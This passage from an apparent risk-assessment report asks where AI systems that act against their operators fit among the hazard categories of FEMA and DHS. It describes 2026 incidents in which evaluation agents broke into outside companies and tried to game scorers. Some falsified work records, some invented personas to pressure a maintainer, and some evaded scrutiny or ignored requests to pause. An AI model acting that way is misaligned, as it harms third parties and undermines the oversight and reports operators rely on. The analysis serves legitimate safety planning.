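Many emergency managers would say these distinctions matter less than they appear to, because planners set THIRA targets based on impacts. This is a good argument for shelter, since a bed is as useful after a bombing as after a flood, but planners still have to choose which events to use when estimating how many beds they need.

FEMA's *2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA)* applied the method to the whole country. It began with 59 threats and hazards and reduced them to nine scenarios, which it described as a mix of natural and human-caused. The public version names seven, all natural: two earthquakes, three hurricanes, a pandemic and severe space weather. FEMA withheld the other two as too sensitive, and at least one of them must be human-caused if that description is accurate.

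None of the nine was a technological accident, because FEMA judged that technological hazards would probably be secondary to another incident, as when an earthquake breaks a dam. This explanation is in a footnote, which also appears in an unofficial Ukrainian translation, FEMA's *2019 Національна система ідентифікації загроз і небезпек та оцінки ризиків (THIRA)* (2019).

That is reasonable for the dam, but it doesn't cover accidents that no other disaster triggers, such as a reactor meltdown caused by operator error. It also works only if the main scenario includes the secondary damage. FEMA acknowledged that many of the plans and models it used left out follow-on events, and that its assessment didn't count national knock-on effects such as broken supply chains. A technological failure could therefore be left out twice, first as a scenario because it was secondary, and then from the earthquake's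 estimated impacts because the model covered only the initial damage.

FEMA set no minimum probability for incidents, partly because many realistic and demanding events had no authoritative probability estimates. An incident could get onto the first list if something similar had happened before, if experts considered it a real threat or if federal officials had already planned for it. Missing data limited the choice of incidents more. Where FEMA could find no modeling data for a catastrophic incident, it considered a similar one that had some. This favors hazards that scientists have studied for decades. A new kind of failure could get onto the first list on expert opinion alone and still be replaced by one that is easier to model.

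FEMA described the effects of its scenarios with 29 standard impacts, including deaths and people needing shelter. In the pandemic scenario, for example, 48 million people would go to outpatient care. Using the same measures for every scenario lets officials compare an earthquake with an epidemic, but FEMA warned that people might wrongly assume an impact is unimportant if it has no standard measure. The loss of a state's medical records would show up only indirectly, for instance in the number of hospitals that couldn't function.

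The 22 targets that FEMA wrote from these impacts cover response, recovery and the capabilities common to all five mission areas. One is to restore a given number of health care and social service facilities within a given time, which FEMA had still left blank in 2019. FEMA wrote no targets for the specialized work of Prevention or Protection, such as intercepting a threat or securing a computer network. The national assessment therefore supports the view that cause matters little for the work that begins once people are hurt. It didn't test that view for the work of stopping an incident, where planners most need to know whether a threat will react to what they do.

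## AI systems that act against their operators

An AI system can cause harm its operator didn't want in at least four ways. Suppose the water utility in Alder County uses an AI system to run its pumps and tells it to keep the electricity bill down without touching the alarms.

| Case | What happens at the utility |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | A software error makes the system read a full tank as empty, and the pumps run until the tank overflows. |
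| Forbidden means | The system switches off a low-pressure alarm, because the alarm keeps starting an expensive pump. |
| Resisting correction | An engineer turns the alarm back on. The system switches it off again and locks the engineer's account. |
| Hostile direction | A criminal takes over the system and orders it to drain the tanks until the utility pays. |

FEMA's definitions already cover malfunctions, which are system failures, and hostile direction, which involves a human adversary. Cases where an AI system uses forbidden means or resists correction are harder to classify, because the system works and nobody wants the harm, yet the harmful action serves an objective.

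A goal-directed AI system selects actions for their expected effect on an objective and tries other actions when the first ones fail. The term implies nothing about consciousness. A thermostat also serves an objective, but it doesn't try another heat source if the furnace breaks. An engineer could test the pumps in a similar way. Repairing the faulty sensor ends the malfunction, but a goal-directed system that can no longer reach the alarm settings may find another way to keep the expensive pump off.

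A system that uses forbidden means might still stop when told to, while one that resists correction keeps going, perhaps because stopping would leave its task unfinished. "Forbidden" also has to include actions the operator would obviously have refused but never thought to mention. For example, no utility writes a rule against phoning in a false bomb threat to empty the control room. Several of the 2026 incidents count as using forbidden means only under this broader definition.

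### What "loss of control" means

Researchers and legislators often discuss such systems as cases of loss of control, but the term doesn't match any of the four cases exactly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition depends on whether oversight fails and what results, not on why the system acted, so a malfunction that nobody could stop might qualify. The definition might exclude the pump controller, which has only one job and so isn't general-purpose.

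Somani and colleagues also found that the safety frameworks AI companies publish give no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, proposed a scale that could help fill this gap. They began with existing definitions, which differ on how severe a loss of control must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". When an AI coding tool deleted a company's production database despite an instruction to change nothing, the event arguably met the European definition but not the report's, because people regained control easily.

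Their answer was to separate three degrees:

| Degree | Meaning | Boundary | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

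Stix and colleagues based the lower boundary on the SNRA, whose team set a minimum of $1 billion for a cyberattack on data in 2011, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control, so the deleted database is a deviation.

The last column comes from a review of 130 works, in which researchers found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for them to estimate its cost. Four end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. For half of the 12, the researchers found a published cost estimate for the same or a very similar event. They made rough calculations of their own for the rest.

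They then placed each scenario on two scales from 0 to 100, one for severity and one for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. The scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the cost instead of adding to it:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The SNRA threshold scores 62, almost two-thirds of the way up the scale, although the cost at the top is nearly 400,000 times the threshold. The cheapest scenario costs about $30 billion, around 20 times the threshold.

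Stix and colleagues infer from the lack of scenarios below $1.4 billion that people don't use "loss of control" for small events. That is plausible, but the lack is weak evidence for it because people who write scenarios about AI tend to choose disasters.

The researchers acknowledge that cost may not be the perfect measure, that their boundaries aren't exact and that they used the same cost estimate for both scales. The shared estimate matters most because it gives every scenario identical scores for severity and persistence. The method therefore can't represent a system that does little damage but is very hard to stop, or a trading program that loses $2 billion in a minute but halts at the first command.

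The choice of a $1 billion threshold is also open to question. It is the highest economic threshold in the 2011 SNRA, and the SNRA team dropped it in 2015. If an AI system opened a dam's gates and drowned one person, the harm could reach the SNRA's threshold for a cyberattack with physical effects and still count as a deviation on this scale. The $1 billion figure remains a convenient marker of size, but it doesn't measure whether anyone could stop the system.

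Stix and colleagues expect that either misalignment or "pure malfunctions" could cause a loss of control. Misalignment roughly means that a system's aims or methods differ from those its developers intended. "Loss of control" can therefore cover a malfunction as well as a system using forbidden means or resisting correction, so an analyst who knows that control was lost still has to find out which of these happened.

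### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public models have. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

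Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents working on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

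The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents could already produce the flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way, so they tried to find out how to fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own review, similarly said that the agent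 "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026).

There is strong evidence that the agents were goal-directed. They tried one approach after another for days, divided the work among themselves, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assignment. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, "Yet goal solution."

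Some of the agents' behavior counts against the idea that all 700 shared a single plan, but much less against the idea that each was pursuing a goal, even if it got that goal from another agent. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the others. Agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. When one hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, but they could still have been pursuing a goal, because a goal-directed system acts on the effect it expects, and these agents expected the scorer to be stricter than it was.

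The evidence that the agents resisted correction is weaker. They did a good deal of research into altering the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. They were apparently trying to deceive the scorer, but OpenAI's staff relied on the same kind of records to find out what had happened, so the agents could weaken human oversight without intending to. OpenAI had also wiped an earlier message board when it repaired the affected system at the start of July, and agents built another within days. This looks more like rediscovery of the same trick than defiance, because the agents were stuck on test tasks and looking for help. OpenAI did not include resistance to being shut down among the four patterns of misalignment it identified in the incident, which were cheating for reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks,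 unauthorized communication, and adopting goals from other agents.

METR based its finding about motive mainly on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what caused their behavior. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

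### Three organizations and a false assumption

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April.

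These models also had to find a flag. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, they could reach the internet. Three models did different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. In four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
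- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic saw "no evidence" that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts partly support it. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and set no limits on where to look, so most of the blame belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

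A system can act against its operator while pursuing an assigned goal, without having a goal of its own. How each model reacted to signs that its target was real matters more. Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four runs that its target was real but never stopped for that reason, though in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

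The Opus 4.7 runs are therefore the best examples of forbidden means, at least from the moment the model recognized a real company. The Mythos 5 run is ambiguous because the model's false belief may have been either sincere or convenient, insofar as those words apply to a model. It kept finding ways around practical obstacles to publishing the package, and Anthropic thought that going to such lengths should have made it reconsider, whatever it believed. None of the runs is a clear example of resisting correction, because nobody was watching in real time and so nobody tried to correct the models.

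### Nineteen actions in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to navigate a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

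In this case AISI wanted to test the models' full capabilities, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents therefore didn't have to escape from anything. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of its first security alert and found no resulting harm outside the test. It noted, however, that in several cases only human vigilance had kept an attempt from succeeding.

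AISI described the behavior as "goal-directed deception", with good reason. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It turned to deception to complete the task, and continued after other routes had failed. The difficulty of the task explains only part of this behavior. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in others it broke the rules even though it had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

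The main doubt is about when the agent understood that its actions were real. AISI couldn't establish this and called the evidence mixed. An agent that lies to a fictional maintainer in a game is still pursuing a goal, but it may not be doing anything its operator would object to.

If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21 percent isn't a reliable guide to what a new run would do, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity.

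When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. This comes close to resisting correction, but the challenge came from outside AISI, so the agent was evading a stranger's scrutiny rather than its operator's. AISI was able to end the runs.

### Incidents from October to December

Reports of similar events continued through the autumn, some in much less detail. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed what may be the clearest example of an AI system using means its operator had forbidden. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*, a brief secondhand account, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted a federal form after being expressly told not to, which is unusual among these cases. The agents also sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and used a flaw in a state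 website to get data without paying.

India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued an advisory on October 15. AI developers had told it that their agents, during research and testing, had reached the live systems of several Indian organizations and read business records, including personal data, according to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. None of the organizations had noticed. A senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was relatively limited (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). OpenAI had already apologized to Australia in September after its agents accessed four government websites, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*.

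The same Indian advisory described criminals who used AI agents to attack companies for money. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, rightly objects to treating these attacks and the developers' errant tests as a single story about rogue AI. It gives another example of attackers directing AI agents, a campaign reported in September that compromised at least 395 organizations in 48 countries through their print-management software. A victim that finds traces of someone else's agent in its records may not be able to tell whether an attacker directed the agent or a developer's test went wrong.

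On October 20, a test involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon began to go wrong. The testing company, Trajectory Labs, had asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark in question. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch had set up, along with 487 messages, and posed as Epoch employees in some of the messages. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on November 2, according to *Niewinny asystent?* on the Polish technology site GeekWeek. Epoch didn't independently verify which model was involved. The agents' persistence is good evidence of goal-directed behavior but weaker evidence that they were acting against their operator, because the operator had given them an impossible task and ordered them not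 to stop.

The incident OpenAI disclosed on November 18 is harder to classify. After a reset of its context (the working information available to it), an agent wrote but never ran scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in what a model reads, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Although secretly copying email looks purposeful, this was a malfunction if the scripts served no objective.

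*Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent that was trying to obtain its cloud credentials, and that related attacks succeeded at two other companies. The agent's autonomy isn't enough to classify the case. It would be an example of hostile direction if a criminal sent the agent after those credentials, however little help the agent needed, and of forbidden means if the agent had strayed from a legitimate task.

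### How large the losses were

None of these accounts reports a death, or a loss near the SNRA's economic thresholds for cyberattacks. The comparison is approximate because the accounts mostly describe what the agents accessed and not what it cost, but the gap is wide. The 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's package would have had to lose an average of about $67 million each to meet the $1 billion threshold for an attack on data. The known incidents are also a minimum. AI developers discovered the Indian intrusions and Anthropic's three by checking their own records, and the victims they could contact hadn't noticed, so a developer that never checked would have had nothing to disclose.

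On Stix and colleagues' scale, all of these incidents would be deviations, which they describe as brief and simple to stop at little or no cost. That description fits the AISI incident, which ended within about an hour of the alert, but it fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. OpenAI's agents were active for more than a week before the company understood what they were doing, and it then delayed major training runs. At a conference in November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the incident a "significant loss of control" because the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The incident cost little but was hard to notice and stop, and a scale that measures both cost and difficulty in dollars can't show that difference.

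## Whether the technological category can hold such a system

Most of the case for classing an AI system that acts against its operator as a technological hazard works by elimination. An analyst rules out an attack and an act of nature, which leaves an accident. The argument has five premises:

1. The human-caused category covers only what an adversary does on purpose.
2. An adversary, as DHS defines one, is an individual, group, organization or government.
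3. An AI system is none of these.
4. An AI system acts against its operator because the people who built or deployed it made a mistake.
5. Harm that comes from a mistake is accidental, and the SNRA classes accidents as technological.

Official texts support this reasoning. According to *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011*, one of the SNRA team's central goals was to compare adversarial threats with "non-adversarial (natural and accidental) hazards". In a note on strategic risk, DHS similarly lists adversaries, natural hazards and "non-adversarial human actions, such as accidents" as sources of risk. Under both divisions, a pump controller that does harm nobody wanted fits only among the accidents.

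The SNRA's instructions on cyberattacks come closest to addressing the case. According to *Cyber Event affecting Data* (2015), a draft summary of the SNRA's entry on attacks on data, the team asked intelligence experts to consider events that "any type of human actor" had caused intentionally. An expert who followed that wording would have left out a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because no person chose that target. In 2013 the team changed "attack" to "event" in the entry's name to address stakeholders' concerns, but the draft still specifies a human actor.

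This exclusion gives the argument only limited support. The SNRA team estimated risk one entry at a time, and the technological list had no entry for computer failures without an attacker. An AI system could therefore fall into the technological category by elimination and still have no entry under which to estimate its risk.

### Can software be an adversary?

The DHS Lexicon's wording suggests that a machine can't be an adversary. Its definition of a threat includes the broad word "entity", which could cover a machine, but its definition of an adversary doesn't. The omission may not have been deliberate, because in 2010 DHS had little reason to think about software that chose its own targets. The Lexicon also came with a revision form, which officials could use to propose adding the word.

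On the most literal reading of DHS's definition, the company running the agents might be the adversary, even if everyone there wanted the agents to stop. FEMA's definition rules this out because it requires intentional action, and OpenAI didn't intend to attack Hugging Face.

Whether an AI system can have intent is harder to settle. The DHS Lexicon's main definition of intent refers to a state of mind, and nobody can currently establish whether an AI system has one. But a note to the same entry describes an adversary's intent as the "desire or design" to conduct a type of attack. A design in this sense is a plan, and a system can follow a plan whether or not it desires anything.

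The better reading of intent depends on what the analyst needs to know. A prosecutor needs a person to hold responsible, but a risk analyst uses intent to predict what the source of harm will do next. At Alder County's water utility, for example, the analyst would want to know whether locking the alarm settings will end the trouble or lead the controller to find another way to save electricity. The controller's past behavior is good evidence about that, whether or not the controller has a mind. Selecting actions for their effect is therefore enough to count as intent when estimating risk.

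Accepting this wouldn't make the controller an adversary, because DHS also requires an adversary to be one of four kinds of actor. But it would weaken the conclusion that the harm was accidental. An intentional hazard needs only a deliberate action or "a planned course of action", and the steps the controller worked out to keep the expensive pump off would count as a planned course of action. The controller could then be an intentional hazard under the Lexicon and a technological hazard under FEMA's classification, which has no category for intention without an adversary.

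The Lexicon's terms for attacks also depend on the word "adversary". DHS defines a target as something an adversary chose, and an attack path as the steps an adversary takes to plan and carry out an attack. Analysts who kept strictly to these definitions and denied that the agents were adversaries couldn't call Hugging Face a target. They would also have no official terms for where a running system might go next and how it might get there, though in practice they would probably use the DHS terms anyway.

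### What a mistake at the start settles

The premise that somebody made a mistake fits some of the 2026 incidents well, such as the one in which Anthropic and its supplier had misunderstood each other about internet access. The premise is weaker when nobody was careless. If the utility bought a well-tested controller and followed all of the maker's instructions, and the controller still switched off the alarm, it would be difficult to find negligence or error. DHS's definition of an accidental hazard also includes "unintended failure", which does apply, but it applies to anything the developers didn't want, so it tells us little about the system that acted.

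"Failure" also has to be read somewhat broadly. The controller kept the electricity bill down, as the utility had asked, but the restriction on how it could do so failed. FEMA's definition covers failures of "systems and structures", and a set of permissions is arguably a system, so the broader reading is tolerable.

Even a clear mistake doesn't determine the category. The SNRA has events in all three categories that can start with one:

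| Event | A mistake that can start it | What happens next | SNRA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | The owner puts off repairs | Water breaks through the weak point | Technological |
| Foot-and-mouth disease | A traveler brings in the virus | The virus spreads from herd to herd | Natural |
| Antibiotic resistance | People overuse the drugs | Bacteria adapt to them | Natural |
| Cyberattack on data | A programmer leaves a flaw in the software | An attacker exploits the flaw | Human-caused |

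The categories seem to depend more on what directly causes the harm than on who made the first mistake. A coding error doesn't make a data theft an accident, because a thief still had to exploit the error. When an AI system acts against its operators, the system itself directly causes the harm, so an analyst who points to its developers' error must still decide what kind of thing the system is.

Mass migration is a better precedent for the technological label. The 2015 team classed it as technological because people cause it without intending the harm. But migrants choose where to cross, and many will try another route if guards close the first. The technological category already contains an event whose participants pursue goals and respond to obstacles. The precedent is limited because migrants aren't something people built, and the team never had to estimate how migrants would react to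 a defense.

### Antibiotic resistance as a precedent

The 2015 team also listed a natural hazard that reacts to countermeasures: antibiotic-resistant bacteria. *Antibiotic Resistant Strains* (2015), a draft chapter for the assessment, explains that an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, but those with a protective gene survive, multiply and can pass the gene to other bacteria. Resistance to one drug can extend to a whole class of related drugs. The chapter cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that resistant infections affect two million Americans a year and kill 23,000 of them.

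This contradicts the Lexicon, which treats natural hazards as non-adaptive. Federal officials also named antibiotic overuse as the main cause of rising resistance, but they still didn't move resistance to the technological category. Neither adaptation nor human error determined the category, so adaptation alone isn't enough to classify an AI system as adversarial.

Antibiotic resistance is only partly comparable to an AI system acting against its operators. Resistance spreads over many generations because the susceptible bacteria die, without any bacterium looking for a way around the drug. An AI agent can try a dozen workarounds in an afternoon and choose each one based on what it learned from the last. The team also studied antibiotic resistance only qualitatively, so the choice of category did not affect any estimate.

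The precedent is more useful as a guide to response. The government's strategy included better monitoring, new drugs and stewardship of existing antibiotics, which means using them sparingly so they keep working. Stewardship makes sense only against a hazard that adapts, so officials could plan for adaptation without calling the bacteria adversaries. Dominey-Howes, Bajorek and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the emergency risk management process to tackle the crisis of antibiotic resistance*, proposed going further and treating resistance as a disaster risk, because resistant infections threaten as many lives as common natural disasters such as earthquakes.

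### Two barriers and ten tries

A label that fits the definitions may still lead analysts to the wrong method. Accident records are useful when the source of harm doesn't react. Past dam failures can help analysts estimate next year's risk because a river doesn't adapt to the dams that held.

The Lexicon's event tree illustrates the difficulty. This diagram starts with an attempted attack and branches at each barrier. The attack succeeds only if the guards and the security equipment both fail, so DHS multiplies their failure rates of 10 and 30 percent to get a 3 percent chance of success.

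Multiplying the rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. The full calculation multiplies the chance that the guards fail by the chance that the equipment fails when the guards have failed. If whatever defeats the guards always defeats the equipment too, that second chance is 100 percent, and the attack succeeds whenever the guards fail, which is 10 percent of the time. That is the maximum if the separate failure rates are right, because the barriers can't both fail more often than the guards do.

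Repeated attempts also raise the figure. One attempt at 3 percent fails 97 percent of the time, and ten independent attempts all fail about 74 percent of the time (0.97 multiplied by itself ten times). That leaves a 26 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| One attempt, independent barriers | 3% |
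| One attempt, and whatever defeats the guards also defeats the equipment | 10% |
| Ten independent attempts at 3% each | 26% |
| Ten attempts that all depend on the same hidden flaw | 3% |
| Ten attempts, starting at 3% and gaining one percentage point each time | 54% |

In the fourth row, the first attempt succeeds if the flaw exists. Otherwise, repeating it doesn't help.

Only the last row requires a source that adapts. A storm that cuts power to both the guard post and the equipment could produce the 10 percent figure, and a careless driver who backs a truck toward the same tank ten times could produce the 26 percent. Engineers know how to include a shared power supply or repeated trials in their calculations. An adapting system breaks a different assumption, that the chances stay the same. It can learn from each failed attempt, and it may turn to another barrier when one is strengthened.

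The same thing could happen at Alder County's utility. Suppose the operator on duty misses a dangerous drop in pressure 10 percent of the time, an automatic cutoff fails 30 percent of the time, and both rely on the low-pressure alarm. A controller that switches off the alarm disables both barriers with one action. The separate failure rates then no longer apply, because an operator with no alarm will miss far more than 10 percent of pressure drops. The chance that both barriers fail could therefore rise well above 10 percent. A better cutoff wouldn't help if it relied on the same alarm.

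Human attackers cause this problem too. A National Academies committee that studied security at US nuclear weapons facilities listed the interactions and dependencies among security measures as one of three major shortcomings. AI agents can also link separate attempts, as they did in the British test by reusing one another's accounts.

### What a new label wouldn't repair

Moving AI systems to the human-caused category wouldn't fix these calculations. As the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged, the SNRA didn't model how terrorists react to defenses either, so the error in the example of the two industrial sites would remain.

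An AI system acting against its operators might not get a risk estimate at all. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, the SNRA team took both likelihoods and figures for deaths, illnesses and economic losses from DHS's existing terrorism assessment, according to *Adversarial Events* (2015). The team had no such source for AI systems, and it couldn't estimate the damage even from cyberattacks, the most similar hazard.

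The technological label could still make analysts less likely to consult experts, since the SNRA team did so mainly for attacks. That would matter because experts can at least consider how a system might adapt. But the team's practice was a habit, and nothing prevents analysts from consulting experts about accidents too. The team itself looked beyond accident records for reactors.

Reinhardt and Jha, in *Modeling Adversary Decisions in Nuclear Security Risk Analysis*, trace probabilistic risk assessment to a 1975 study of reactor accidents. Critics argue that the method is unsuited to attackers because it assumes independent inputs, takes probabilities from past frequencies and describes a static situation. Reinhardt and Jha blame these failures on poor practice rather than the method itself. They argue that analysts can use Bayesian methods, which revise a probability as evidence arrives,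 to represent what adversaries want, know and can do, and how they decide.

The event tree can represent a weakness shared by the guards and the equipment. DHS notes that the tree's probabilities are conditional, so an analyst can raise the equipment's chance of failure from 30 percent to 100 percent on the branch where the guards have failed. But the analyst has to know about the weakness first, so the tree will omit any route past both barriers that nobody has thought of.

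In one respect, the behavior of AI systems is easier for analysts to estimate than that of terrorists, because they can run the same model thousands of times in the same setting and read what it did. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs give the kind of frequency that no intelligence agency could obtain for a terrorist cell. However, the figure applies only to those models, tasks and safeguards, and a new model can make it obsolete. Test results would improve on accident records, but they too can mislead, because a model may behave differently if it concludes that it is in a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its malicious package.

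### Beginnings, ends and double counting

The SNRA's rules about what counts as an event also cause problems. With few exceptions, the assessment covers only events with a distinct beginning and end, which *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015* calls "contingent" risks, and leaves out "persistent" ones.

The break-in at Hugging Face would pass this test, since it began during an evaluation and ended when people contained it. A system that resists correction might not, because the event would continue until someone could stop it. A strict reading of the test would exclude a permanent loss of control, which is the worst version of the hazard. It would also exclude thousands of agents that each broke a minor rule every day, because their combined harm would be a persistent risk.

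Officials haven't applied the rule strictly. The 2015 team made an explicit exception for climate change. It also listed antibiotic resistance, which harms people every year and has no obvious end, without mentioning an exception. The rule is therefore a weak reason to leave out AI systems, but a planner would still have to decide when to start and stop counting.

Double counting is a more practical problem. Suppose an AI system overfills a reservoir until the dam gives way and five people drown. If the system is a technological hazard, the SNRA's entry for accidental dam failures already covers those deaths, and a separate entry for AI systems would count them again. The team could assign the deaths by cause, as it did when it put hacked dams under cyberattacks. It would then have to remove every failure caused by an AI system from the dam estimate, and to do that it would need to know how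 often such systems cause dam failures.

Purely digital harm is easier to separate. No existing entry covers data that AI systems destroyed on their own, so a new entry for it wouldn't overlap with the others. But if investigators couldn't establish whether a criminal had directed an AI agent, analysts might count the loss twice or leave it out.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The four cases at the water utility get different results for the definition, the method and the plans:

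| Case | Does the technological definition fit? | Do accident records fit? | Do plans for accidents fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Yes | Yes, if the records cover similar equipment | Yes |
| Forbidden means | Yes, by elimination | Only while the system keeps to the same behavior | Mostly, if it stops when told to |
| Resisting correction | Yes by elimination, but the appeal to a mistake is weaker | No | For helping residents, but not for stopping the system |
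| Hostile direction | No, it is human-caused | No | For helping residents, but not for finding the attacker |

The definition fits least well when the system resists correction. Before the engineer turns the alarm back on, the developers' mistake explains most of the harm. Afterward, the system has undone the engineer's repair, so the explanation must include what it did to keep the alarm off as well as the original mistake. The system still falls into the technological category by elimination, because it isn't a person or an organization. That classification is correct under the definitions, but it doesn't help the engineer regain control.

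The category matters little to the people who lose their water. In all four cases they need bottled water, and the hospital needs a backup supply. Plans differ in how they deal with the source. A crew that closes the valve on a leaking chlorine tank can expect it to stay closed. If a controller resists correction, the crew has to disconnect it from the pumps, cancel its passwords and check for other accounts it could use to get back in. The crew should also measure the pressure by hand, because the controller's readings may be wrong. A technological plan could include all these steps, but a planner who adapted one written for a broken pump would probably leave them out.

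Some measures designed for attackers would also work on the controller. DHS defines a deterrent as a measure that works by "instilling fear, doubt, or anxiety". One form it gives is the threat of punishment, which has no obvious effect on a pump controller. The other is an obstacle, such as a fence or checkpoint, that makes success look less likely. A system that selects actions for their expected effect may abandon one it expects to fail, without feeling any doubt. But like a human attacker, it may then try something else.

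Planners therefore need to consider what else the system could try. The National Research Council (2011) recommended that officials responsible for nuclear weapons sites write scenarios from an adversary's perspective and consider a comprehensive range of capabilities, strategies and tactics. Alder County could do the same for its pump controller by listing the equipment and accounts it can reach, the instructions it is trying to satisfy and the safeguards that restrict it. The county's emergency manager could complete this list without first deciding whether the controller is an adversary.

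## Other ways to classify such a system

Alder County can plan for one pump controller without deciding what category of hazard it is. The team behind a national risk assessment has to choose a category, because it must place each hazard on the list, define it and estimate its risk.

Officials could classify an AI system that acts against its operator in at least four ways. They could widen the definition of an adversary, add a category, list such systems as a cross-cutting hazard, or replace the categories with a set of separate attributes. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of all four because investigators documented it well and no person chose the target.

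### Where officials have put AI so far

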